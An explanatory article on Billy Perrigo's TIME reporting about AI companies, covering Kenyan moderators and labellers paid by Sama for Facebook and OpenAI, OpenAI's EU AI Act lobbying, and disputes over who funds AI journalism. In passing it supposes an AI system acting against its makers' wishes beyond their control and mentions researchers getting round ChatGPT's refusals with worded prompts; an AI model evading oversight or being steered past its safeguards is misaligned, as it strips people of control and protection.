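# Billy Perrigo's reporting on AI companies: what they pledged and what they did

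## Who Billy Perrigo is and how the reporting is done

Billy Perrigo is a journalist who covers the technology industry for the American news magazine TIME from its London bureau. His best-known stories are about AI companies, including Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). In much of this work, he compares a company's public statements about safety, ethics or regulation with its contracts, its dealings with officials or its later statements. His investigation into Facebook's content moderators in Kenya was a finalist for the 2022 Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing, according to his TIME author page, *Billy Perrigo*.

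Perrigo also writes *In the Loop*, a newsletter on AI that TIME (2025) launched with Perrigo and Andrew R. Chow as its authors. The magazine's editor in chief and executive editor, Jacobs and Altman (2026), in *Growing TIME’s AI Coverage*, told staff that August that they planned to take the newsletter to five days a week, and counted Perrigo among the correspondents on the AI beat. The main stories so far are these:

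- February 2022: "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop", on the people in Nairobi who reviewed violent and abusive posts for Facebook.
- January 2023: an investigation of the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour.
- June 2023: OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.
- July 2023: a cover story from Karnataka, India, where, as Jacobs (2023) told readers, Perrigo interviewed the head of Karya, a start-up trying to give the rural poor a share of the AI boom.
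- August 2025: British lawmakers' complaint that Google had broken a safety pledge with its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- 24 February 2026: the news that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its safety policy.
- 11 March 2026: a cover story on Anthropic and its fight with the Pentagon, written with Harry Booth.
- 15 September 2026: Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, reported on alarm inside the industry after the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

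Perrigo's beat is broader than his investigations. In the spring and summer of 2026 he also wrote about a data centre above the Arctic Circle, Mozilla's plans for open-source AI and a London robot that assembles lunches.

### The evidence and its limits

The investigations draw on four kinds of evidence. Leaked contracts and payslips showed what OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama and what Sama paid its workers. Freedom of information requests, which let anyone ask a public body for its records, produced the paper OpenAI sent to European officials. The Facebook story relied mainly on testimony from workers, especially the former moderator Daniel Motaung. Anthropic officials explained the company's change of policy on the record.

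A contract can settle a dispute about a wage, but it can't show how the work affected the worker. Official records can show what a company asked a government for, but it is usually harder to establish whether the request changed the law. On-record interviews are limited because the company chooses whom to offer and how much to show. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth described spending three days inside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for the March 2026 story, with nearly a dozen interviews, and thanked an Anthropic employee by name for the access. Booth and Perrigo then telephoned Defense Department officials and people familiar with both sides of the negotiations, which helps offset the company's control over access.

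Perrigo's fullest account of the work is in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023). The OpenAI investigation grew out of the Facebook one. After publishing the Facebook story, Perrigo learned that the same outsourcing company had also worked for OpenAI. ChatGPT came out during the reporting, so a story about an obscure supplier now also concerned a product that was getting worldwide attention.

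Much of the interview is about how to get testimony without ruining the people who give it. For the Facebook story, TIME worked with the Signals Network, a group that protects whistleblowers. The group put Motaung in touch with a therapist, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. Every other source who asked for anonymity got it. Many workers had signed non-disclosure agreements, which Perrigo thinks often have less legal force than employers suggest, though someone on a very low wage would struggle to test that. Some workers talked because they felt they had little left to lose.

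Perrigo also admitted to being slow to understand that Sama's workers for OpenAI could be traumatized by reading text for weeks on end. It was easy to see how watching videos and looking at images could injure Facebook's moderators. Perrigo understood that text could be traumatic too only after talking with Sama's workers and looking at many samples of what they had read.

The views Perrigo gave CJR are milder than the headlines might suggest. He said OpenAI was right to build protections into its chatbot and had learned lessons that social media companies had spent ten years ignoring, but that it was a shame how the outsourcer handled the work. Asked whether the arrangement was a new form of colonialism, he didn't quite accept the phrase, but said it benefits from historical inequities of power. He thought nobody at OpenAI was acting maliciously, and that most people at Facebook weren't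 either. The closest he came to a thesis was that "incentives matter more than intent in many cases."

Perrigo acknowledged that Sama was only the one known outsourcer to have done this work for ChatGPT, and that there might be others. He also noted that other reporters had already written about the human labour behind social media. OpenAI had just published research suggesting that GPT-4 could moderate content about as well as a person. He thought that if this held up, fewer people would have to read the worst of the internet, but those who had been doing so would lose their jobs.

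### Voluntary commitments and catastrophic risk

If incentives matter more than intent, even a sincere promise is only as reliable as the company's reasons for keeping it when doing so hurts its business. Much of Perrigo's reporting therefore focuses on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the abilities of its models to the safeguards they require. Another is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises on risk assessment, testing and transparency that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

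A regulator can't fine a company merely for breaking such a promise, and the company can often rewrite the text. The law may still apply if, for instance, the promise also appears in a contract, or if a false claim about safety misleads customers or investors. Otherwise the pressure to keep the promise comes from people whose goodwill the company needs, such as its staff, its customers and the governments it deals with, and they can only apply that pressure if they know the promise has been broken.

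The Tarbell Center, a non-profit that funds reporting on AI, warned in a fundraising appeal that voluntary commitments can go unenforced without strong journalism. It argued that reporters can hold companies to their safety policies where regulation is missing. The center was asking for money, which is a reason to treat the claim with some caution. A reporter can show that a company broke its word and embarrass it, but can't force it to run the test it skipped.

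Catastrophic risk, the subject of many of these promises, is the risk that AI causes mass deaths or escapes human control. This could happen mainly if someone used a model to make, say, a biological weapon, or if a system acted against its makers' wishes and they couldn't stop it. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Jacobs recalled in introducing TIME's AI coverage that year.

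Journalists can check claims about wages against payslips, but they have no such record for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They can check whether a company did the testing it promised, but the likelihood of a catastrophe is a matter of expert judgement, and the experts disagree. Journalists' choices about which experts to quote and how alarmed to sound therefore matter a lot, and critics have begun to ask who pays them.

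### The dispute over who funds AI reporting

The argument centres on the Tarbell Center's Tarbell Fellowship, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms for about nine months and pays them a stipend, of up to $50,000 for the 2025 intake. More than 950 people applied for the first round, in 2023, and seven became fellows. Three of them were at TIME by the time the next round was advertised. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, counted four fellows at the magazine over several years.

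The money comes largely from donors who worry about AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving among them. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many people in the movement rank AI among the gravest dangers.

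In late 2025 the conservative *Washington Examiner* criticised the fellowship in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its reporters reviewed the work of that year's fellows, found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics, and presented this as donors paying to have their concerns amplified. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because reporters hired to cover AI will write about safety and regulation whoever pays them, and the review didn't compare the fellows with AI reporters on ordinary salaries. It also included stories on deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which are hardly concerns specific to effective altruists.

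The critics had a better example in an NBC News story by a Tarbell fellow, who reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately about the connection, and NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI was frustrated with the funding rather than the reporting, but readers should have known about the connection from the start.

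David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made a far broader accusation. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" into which a few wealthy donors had put more than $1 billion. That figure, from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, covers work to study or reduce existential risk from AI, a much larger category than journalism. Sacks also pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, against 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is very weak evidence of donors' influence. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view.

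Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a strict firewall separated funders from fellows and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, though none would discuss it on the record. Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

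The firewall answers only part of the objection, because a funder that never touches a story can still affect coverage by choosing who gets to write. Tarbell says it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Yet in its call for the 2025 intake, the Tarbell Fellowship wrote that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and recommended journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks. It's hard to read that as neutral recruitment. But it doesn't make any particular story wrong, and each story's accuracy has to be judged by checking its facts.

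There is no sign that Perrigo has received Tarbell money. He was already a TIME correspondent, with an investigation that had been listed for a prize, before the fellowship for early-career reporters took its first intake. The Tarbell Center names Harry Booth as one of its fellows at TIME, but doesn't name Perrigo. TIME acknowledges Tarbell support, at least on its author pages: TIME's *Tharin Pillay* identifies Pillay as a current Tarbell fellow, while Perrigo's page has no such line. This isn't quite proof, because Tarbell also makes grants for single projects, and staff reporters may apply for them, as Roush (2026) noted in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*.

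Perrigo's closest known connection to the fellowship is a byline shared with Booth. When their Anthropic cover story appeared in March 2026, the media newsletter Breaker said it "pumps up" the company and objected that TIME had left out a detail about Booth's career before joining the magazine. That objection involved Perrigo only as co-author.

Perrigo wrote TIME's September 2026 cover story, *The AI Tipping Point*, alone. It was published on the 15th. The next day, in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover and Readers Weren't Told*, on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) accused the magazine of hiding funding ties behind its "AI alarmism cover", almost certainly meaning that story. A day later, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) renewed the *Washington Examiner*'s attack, this time stressing links between the donors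 and Anthropic. If TIME has taken subsidised reporters from donors with a stake in the debate, its readers can fairly expect to be told. But that is a criticism of TIME, and writing the cover story doesn't mean Perrigo received any of the money.

### TIME's ties to the companies it covers

TIME has other ties to the AI industry besides Tarbell's donors. In June 2024 TIME and OpenAI announced a multi-year deal that lets OpenAI use the magazine's current and archived journalism in its products. Perrigo's two big OpenAI investigations came out in 2023, before the deal, so they can't show whether TIME has softened its coverage since. TIME has also built AI into its own pages. CJR's *An AI Chatbot Joins Time* (2024) covered the December 2024 launch of TIME AI, a set of tools for readers of the Person of the Year story. The magazine also runs events for the industry's leaders and plans to hold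 the first TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington in 2027.

TIME is tied to Anthropic through its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff. Marc Benioff is chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which has a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic named Salesforce's investment arm among the backers of its May 2023 funding round. The stories of early 2026 don't point to a simple effect on Perrigo's coverage. In February he broke the news that Anthropic had dropped its pledge, a story unlikely to please an investor, and two weeks later TIME ran the cover that Breaker found so flattering.

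Benioff also doesn't fit the critics' picture of a press allied with people who fear AI. After the *New York Times* reported that Sacks's government role let him influence policies affecting his own technology investments, Benioff called the article "almost strategic sabotage", according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*. The donors do have a connection to TIME through Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of the magazine, who answered Tani's questions as Coefficient Giving's director of communications.

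## The Kenyan workers who filtered content for Facebook and ChatGPT

Sama was an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with a large workforce in Nairobi. It began as a non-profit called Samasource and later became a business. It mainly did data labelling, which is tagging text or images so that an AI system can learn from the tags. Its clients included Google, Microsoft and Walmart. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company, promised "dignified digital work" and claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

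Sama's website didn't mention Facebook, but since 2019 its Nairobi office had handled Facebook's content moderation for all of sub-Saharan Africa, reviewing posts and removing those that broke the platform's rules. Nearly 200 people there watched videos of murders, rapes, suicides and child sexual abuse. Perrigo (2022) based *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, backed by payslips, contracts and emails. Moderators recruited from other African countries took home about $2.20 an hour, including a relocation bonus, and Kenyans about $1.46. Several said nobody had told them what the work involved before they took it, and two had answered advertisements for call-centre agents.

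Sama expected moderators to decide on each post in about 50 seconds and to be right at least 84% of the time. At that pace, a moderator would review nearly 580 posts in eight hours logged in. In 2018 Ellen Silver, a Facebook vice president, had written that reviewers had no quota and that the company encouraged them to take the time they needed. Meta, Facebook's owner, told Perrigo that it still asked contractors to encourage this. The moderators blamed Sama's managers for the pressure, but thought the managers were afraid of disappointing Facebook.

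In July 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, drafted a petition demanding that Sama double everyone's pay, and more than 100 colleagues joined the group behind it. They threatened to strike within seven days. Two executives flew in from San Francisco, and several workers said they had to choose between withdrawing their names and losing their jobs. The group backed down. That August, while Motaung was preparing papers to register a union, Sama fired him for conduct that it said could amount to bullying and coercion.

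Sama replied that "there never was a strike or labor action". There was no strike because the workers called it off, but Perrigo had seen their petition. The company also said it paid moderators triple the Kenyan minimum wage, invested in training and wellness programmes, and had dismissed three employees for breaking workplace rules. It didn't answer questions about Motaung's dismissal. Meta said it required its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and regularly commissioned independent audits. The audits evidently hadn't led Meta to object to wages that were among the lowest for Facebook moderators anywhere.

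About two weeks after the story, Sama announced a raise of 20,000 shillings ($176) a month for every moderator. Perrigo (2022), in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*, put the increase at 30% to 50%, which brought the lowest take-home pay to about $2.20 an hour.

### Why OpenAI needed labelled abuse

By then other Sama workers in Kenya had spent about three months reading toxic text for OpenAI. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned to write from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet. It had also picked up the internet's violence, sexism and racism, which made it hard to sell. Perrigo (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that cleaning the training text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. OpenAI instead built a second AI system to detect toxic text, as Facebook and other social media companies had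 already done.

Such a filter is a classifier, a program that scores a passage for each category of harm, such as sexual abuse or hate speech. The scores are useless until the program is trained. During training, it scores passages that people have already labelled, and an algorithm compares each score with the label and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many thousands of examples, the program can score passages that nobody has labelled. The developer then chooses a cut-off score above which text is blocked. A stricter cut-off lets less abuse through but blocks some harmless text, perhaps a news report about a murder.

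OpenAI used the filter to check ChatGPT's answers before they reached the user. The filter could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

The examples have to resemble what the filter must catch, so somebody has to read disturbing material. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of snippets, including graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, suicide and torture. The labelling also took judgement, and if labellers decide unclear cases differently, the filter learns an inconsistent rule. In March 2022 one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when its opening made clear that a character hadn't consented but later passages made this unclear. Perrigo found no answer in the documents, and OpenAI declined to comment.

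### The contracts, the workload and the counselling

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for content about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers.

Three of the four workers said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have nearly eight minutes for each passage at 70 a shift, but just over two at 250. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Perrigo's reporting doesn't establish which figure is right. Both could be if Sama's formal quota was lower than what supervisors demanded.

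The accounts of counselling conflict too. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally, and that sessions with wellness counsellors were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could only attend group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions incorrect, and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Workers could have had a right to counselling that managers seldom let them use. A former counsellor in the Facebook office had described this, saying managers repeatedly turned down moderators' requests for breaks.

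### From $12.50 to $1.32

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of labelling. Most of the workers were junior labellers, called agents, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 for handling explicit content, and commission for accuracy and speed. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, earned more.

| | Per hour | Share of OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 | 100% |
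| Agent, lowest take-home pay | $1.32 | 11% |
| Agent, all targets exceeded | $1.44 | 12% |
| Quality analyst, all targets met | $2.00 | 16% |
| Range given by Sama, after tax | $1.46 to $3.74 | 12% to 30% |

The full $200,000 would have bought 16,000 hours of labelling. Agents on the lowest rate would have taken home about $21,000 of it.

Sama explained that the $12.50 hourly rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of the quality analysts and team leaders who worked full-time on the project. That is a fair point, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the rate and an agent's wage. Even if every agent on $1.44 an hour had a personal quality analyst on $2 and a personal team leader on $3.74, the top of Sama's range, the three would take home $7.18 between them. That would leave $5.32 for taxes, benefits, offices and profit, and the real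 teams must have had far fewer supervisors. Sama didn't publish its costs, so its profit on the project is unknown.

### The image job and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images in a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, which appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images and billed $787.50, about 56 cents each. According to the billing document, some of the images fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape or graphic violence. OpenAI didn't say what it wanted the images for.

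Sama said the original agreement hadn't mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent instructions covering "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama stopped the pilot, gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects and dismissed the staff who had accepted the request without proper vetting. It delivered the last labelled text to OpenAI in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

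Four workers said managers gave them a different explanation, blaming the Facebook story that TIME had published on 14 February. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Clients were already uneasy, and a Lufthansa subsidiary had asked Sama to remove evidence of the relationship from its website. The timing suggests that the publicity at least hastened the decision, though the illegal images would have been reason enough to leave.

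When Sama ended its work for OpenAI, the workers no longer had to read disturbing content, but most moved to other projects without the $70 monthly bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and had helped it remove such content from training data. It said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and that it worked hard to limit bias and harmful content. It called classifying and filtering harmful material "a necessary step" towards this. It valued the contracts at about $150,000, and both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 agreed because the contracts were cancelled early.

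OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it took the mental health of its employees and contractors very seriously, and had understood that Sama offered wellness programmes and individual counselling. It said it had also believed that workers could refuse any task without penalty, that there was a limit on their exposure to explicit material, and that only specially trained people handled sensitive information.

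OpenAI acknowledged receiving the 1,400 images but said it had never meant Sama to collect any showing child sexual abuse. It said it didn't need such material for its filters and told its employees to avoid it. It blamed a miscommunication, which it said it had cleared up as soon as Sama raised the matter. The company said it hadn't opened the images, so it couldn't confirm what they showed.

The reply about the images is specific and at least plausible. The reply about working conditions is weaker, because OpenAI said what it understood the conditions to be but not that it had checked them. It was paying people to read accounts of child abuse all week, and it could have required individual counselling and a cap on exposure in the contract, with inspections to enforce them.

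### Was it good pay for Nairobi?

An obvious objection to the story is that $2 an hour might be a decent wage in Kenya, even if it sounds shocking in San Francisco. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had argued in a 2018 BBC interview that much higher pay would distort local labour markets.

Kenya's legal minimum wage varies by job and location. For a general labourer in Nairobi, the minimum at the time was about 13,600 shillings a month, and an agent's basic salary of 21,000 was roughly one and a half times that. A receptionist is a closer match for someone who reads and classifies text all day, and Perrigo gives the Nairobi minimum for that job as $1.52 an hour. The lowest-paid agents took home $1.32, and even the bottom of Sama's own range, $1.46, was below the receptionist minimum. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama, because both pay figures are after tax and governments normally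 set minimum wages before tax, but the agents' pay is still hard to call generous.

Sama could also point to a 2021 study by three MIT researchers, which found that the company's average salary, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the Kenyan minimum wage. That average covers the whole company, so it is weak evidence of what the most junior staff on one project earned.

Mutung'u, who had met newly hired moderators at an informal settlement near Sama's headquarters, told Longreads that the work "looked very dignified" compared with manual labour and that the recruits called it a dream come true. Mutung'u said the mental health problems began afterwards.

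A local wage comparison can show that the job pays better than the alternatives, and it is a fair correction for readers who judge the wage by American prices. But it leaves out what the job does to the person, and it doesn't answer the complaint that the companies left workers to bear most of the cost of the harm. Sama itself accepted that reading this material deserved extra pay, which it set at about $70 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour. That is very little if the work leaves someone needing therapy for years. Workers might reasonably accept a known risk for a better wage, but several of the Facebook moderators said they learned what they would be watching only after moving to Kenya.

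### The lawsuits and the union

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022. TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya* reported the allegations, which also included forced labour. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop doing content moderation and not renew its $3.9 million contract with Facebook, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

That decision led to a bigger case, in which nearly 200 former moderators sued over pay, working conditions and poor mental health support, and asked for a $1.6 billion compensation fund, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* reported. They also said that Sama never issued a proper redundancy notice, and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta argued that the employment court has no jurisdiction because Meta isn't based in Kenya, and that it never employed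 the moderators, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. A Kenyan judge ruled against Meta on this in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024 that the moderators could sue. Neither ruling decided whether their claims were true.

Doctors diagnosed more than 140 people in the case with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused 'severe PTSD'*, which drew on *Guardian* reporting. They were suing over their health, so their rate of illness isn't representative of moderators in general, but it is still a large number of cases from one office. Another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn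 over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Motaung's union was also formed, four years late. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to create the African Content Moderators Union, with help from Kenya's communications workers' union. CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) credited Perrigo's Facebook story with leading to both the lawsuit and the vote. That may give the story too much credit, since the workers had organised, and suffered for it, well before any journalist wrote about them. Data labellers have since formed their own association, which was campaigning against low pay in March 2026, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026).

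Meta moved its moderation work first to Majorel in Kenya and later to Ghana. Lawyers who visited the Ghanaian workers told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that the conditions were the worst they had seen in six years. Meta replied that its contracts require counselling and pay above the local industry standard, much as it had told Perrigo in 2022.

Sama kept labelling data for Meta until the spring of 2026, when Meta ended that contract too. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. About two months earlier, Sama workers had told reporters that they were seeing intimate footage recorded by Meta's smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing suggests that Meta may have dropped Sama because the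 workers spoke out, but it doesn't prove it.

On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, citing a letter to creditors. A claimant who wins against Sama may find little left to collect, so much now depends on whether the courts hold Meta responsible. Meta's responsibility was still in dispute later that month, when the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

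### The 2026 study of moderators' mental health

Perrigo returned to the subject in March 2026 with a story on new research into African moderators. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 moderators from 12 countries and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 49 were former Meta moderators, 78 were current or former TikTok moderators, and seven had worked for other platforms. The researchers left out current Meta moderators because they feared those workers might come under scrutiny for taking part.

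The survey measured distress with the CORE-10, a clinical questionnaire of ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more is severe. The average was 21.9, and 55% of respondents were in the two worst categories. For comparison, the researchers used *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), which found an average of 10.7 among 160 moderators, mainly in Europe and Asia. The African moderators also scored lower on a separate measure of well-being, 19.8 against 22.7.

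One problem with the comparison is that Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' private online groups, many of whose members belong to unions, and people who are suffering may be more likely to join such groups or to answer a survey about mental health. Another is that about 62% of the African sample had left the work, whereas Spence and DeMarco surveyed current employees of one international company. The 44 current TikTok moderators in the African survey are a fairer comparison. They averaged 17.2, still far above 10.7, so employment status probably explains only part of the gap.

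Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1, which the researchers took as evidence that the harm lasts after people leave. The harm may last, but the most distressed people may also be the most likely to quit, and unemployment makes distress worse. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't. All the Meta respondents had left their jobs, and this and unemployment may also help explain why 78% of them were in the two worst categories, compared with 47% of TikTok respondents. Once the researchers adjusted for such factors, they found no significant difference between the two platforms.

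The interviews are the closest check on what Sama's workers had told Perrigo years before. All 15 moderators found the company wellness programmes unhelpful and said what they told counsellors could reach managers. One current TikTok moderator calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see at most 42 people a day, out of more than 200. Sama had left content moderation three years earlier, and other contractors now ran the programmes.

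## What OpenAI and Google told governments

Five months after the story on Kenyan data labellers, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared Sam Altman's public calls for regulation in the spring of 2023 with what OpenAI had asked of European lawmakers. It drew on records of the company's dealings with the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. In May, Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to take a licence away. He also toured world capitals, repeating that AI needed global rules.

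The AI Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules require transparency, traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. GPT-3 didn't fit this scheme well because it was a general-purpose system that could write a poem or rank job candidates. Lawmakers had to decide whether OpenAI or the company using GPT-3 to rank candidates should be responsible for meeting the high-risk rules. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had both lobbied to make the company using the model responsible.

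### The meetings and the White Paper

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left with the impression that OpenAI feared overregulation, but that its staff never said what good regulation would look like.

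OpenAI answered that September in a seven-page White Paper for officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The draft law already exempted developers whose instructions ruled out such uses, unless they had good reason to think someone might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting developers that banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

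That is a good argument. Perrigo doesn't discuss it in his story, though TIME published the full White Paper alongside it. The proposal's weak point is the word "reasonable", because OpenAI didn't say who would judge what was reasonable.

OpenAI also wanted lawmakers to drop a European Parliament amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text that falsely appeared to be written by a human. That could have covered much of GPT-3's output. OpenAI said lawmakers could rely instead on another article of the draft, which required companies to disclose that content was AI-generated.

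The draft required high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, and to repeat it after any "substantial modification". OpenAI also asked for an exemption for changes that improve safety, such as updating a system as hate speech evolves. Under its proposal, if such a change later appeared to do harm, the developer would have to withdraw it and have it assessed. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that, as a general-purpose provider, it might not face these assessments itself, though its customers could.

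The draft also listed recruitment and the assessment of students as high-risk areas. OpenAI accepted that systems that make hiring decisions, or serve as a primary input to them, belonged on the list. It wanted to exclude tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.

OpenAI also supported quick procedures for adding new high-risk uses and for removing uses that proved safe, so not all of its requests would have loosened the law.

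On 31 March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, OpenAI demonstrated its safety features to Commission officials. The company told them it was very important to release models and adjust them as people used them. It also said it could instruct a model to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had got round such refusals with carefully worded prompts.

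### What the Parliament approved

On 14 June 2023, six days before the story appeared, the Parliament approved its version of the Act. This version left out the earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and the amendment on human-sounding text. Instead it had a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent the models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained them on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions. Perrigo didn't report any matching change on safety updates.

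Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, reviewed the White Paper for TIME and said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." She thought the company had used talk of public benefit to mask its financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its precautions, but objected as soon as anyone proposed making those precautions a legal minimum.

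Leufer's criticism goes a little too far, since OpenAI did offer to make misuse assessments and safeguards a legal condition of its exemption. But OpenAI offered them to avoid the much heavier duties on high-risk systems, so he was right that it wanted the law to require less.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft at the time, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. It said it still supported the EU's goal of making sure AI tools are safe.

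### Did OpenAI change the law?

The documents are strong evidence that OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules, but much weaker evidence that its lobbying worked. Perrigo wrote only that the effort "appears to have been a success". Microsoft and Google wanted much the same treatment of general-purpose systems. A month after the White Paper, the US government also warned that the risk-management duties would be very burdensome for developers of these systems, and in some cases impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Lawmakers may also have decided for themselves that treating every chatbot as high-risk was a bad idea.

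Perrigo reported nothing that would establish OpenAI's influence, such as an official's note adopting the company's wording. The best candidate for such influence is the exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, a narrower point that lawmakers added after OpenAI had raised the issue. Leufer said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The implied charge of hypocrisy needs some qualification too. A company can want regulation and still think a particular draft is bad. Altman's proposal to license the most powerful systems is consistent with denying that the ability to draft a job advert makes GPT-3 high-risk. The White Paper also came eight months before his testimony.

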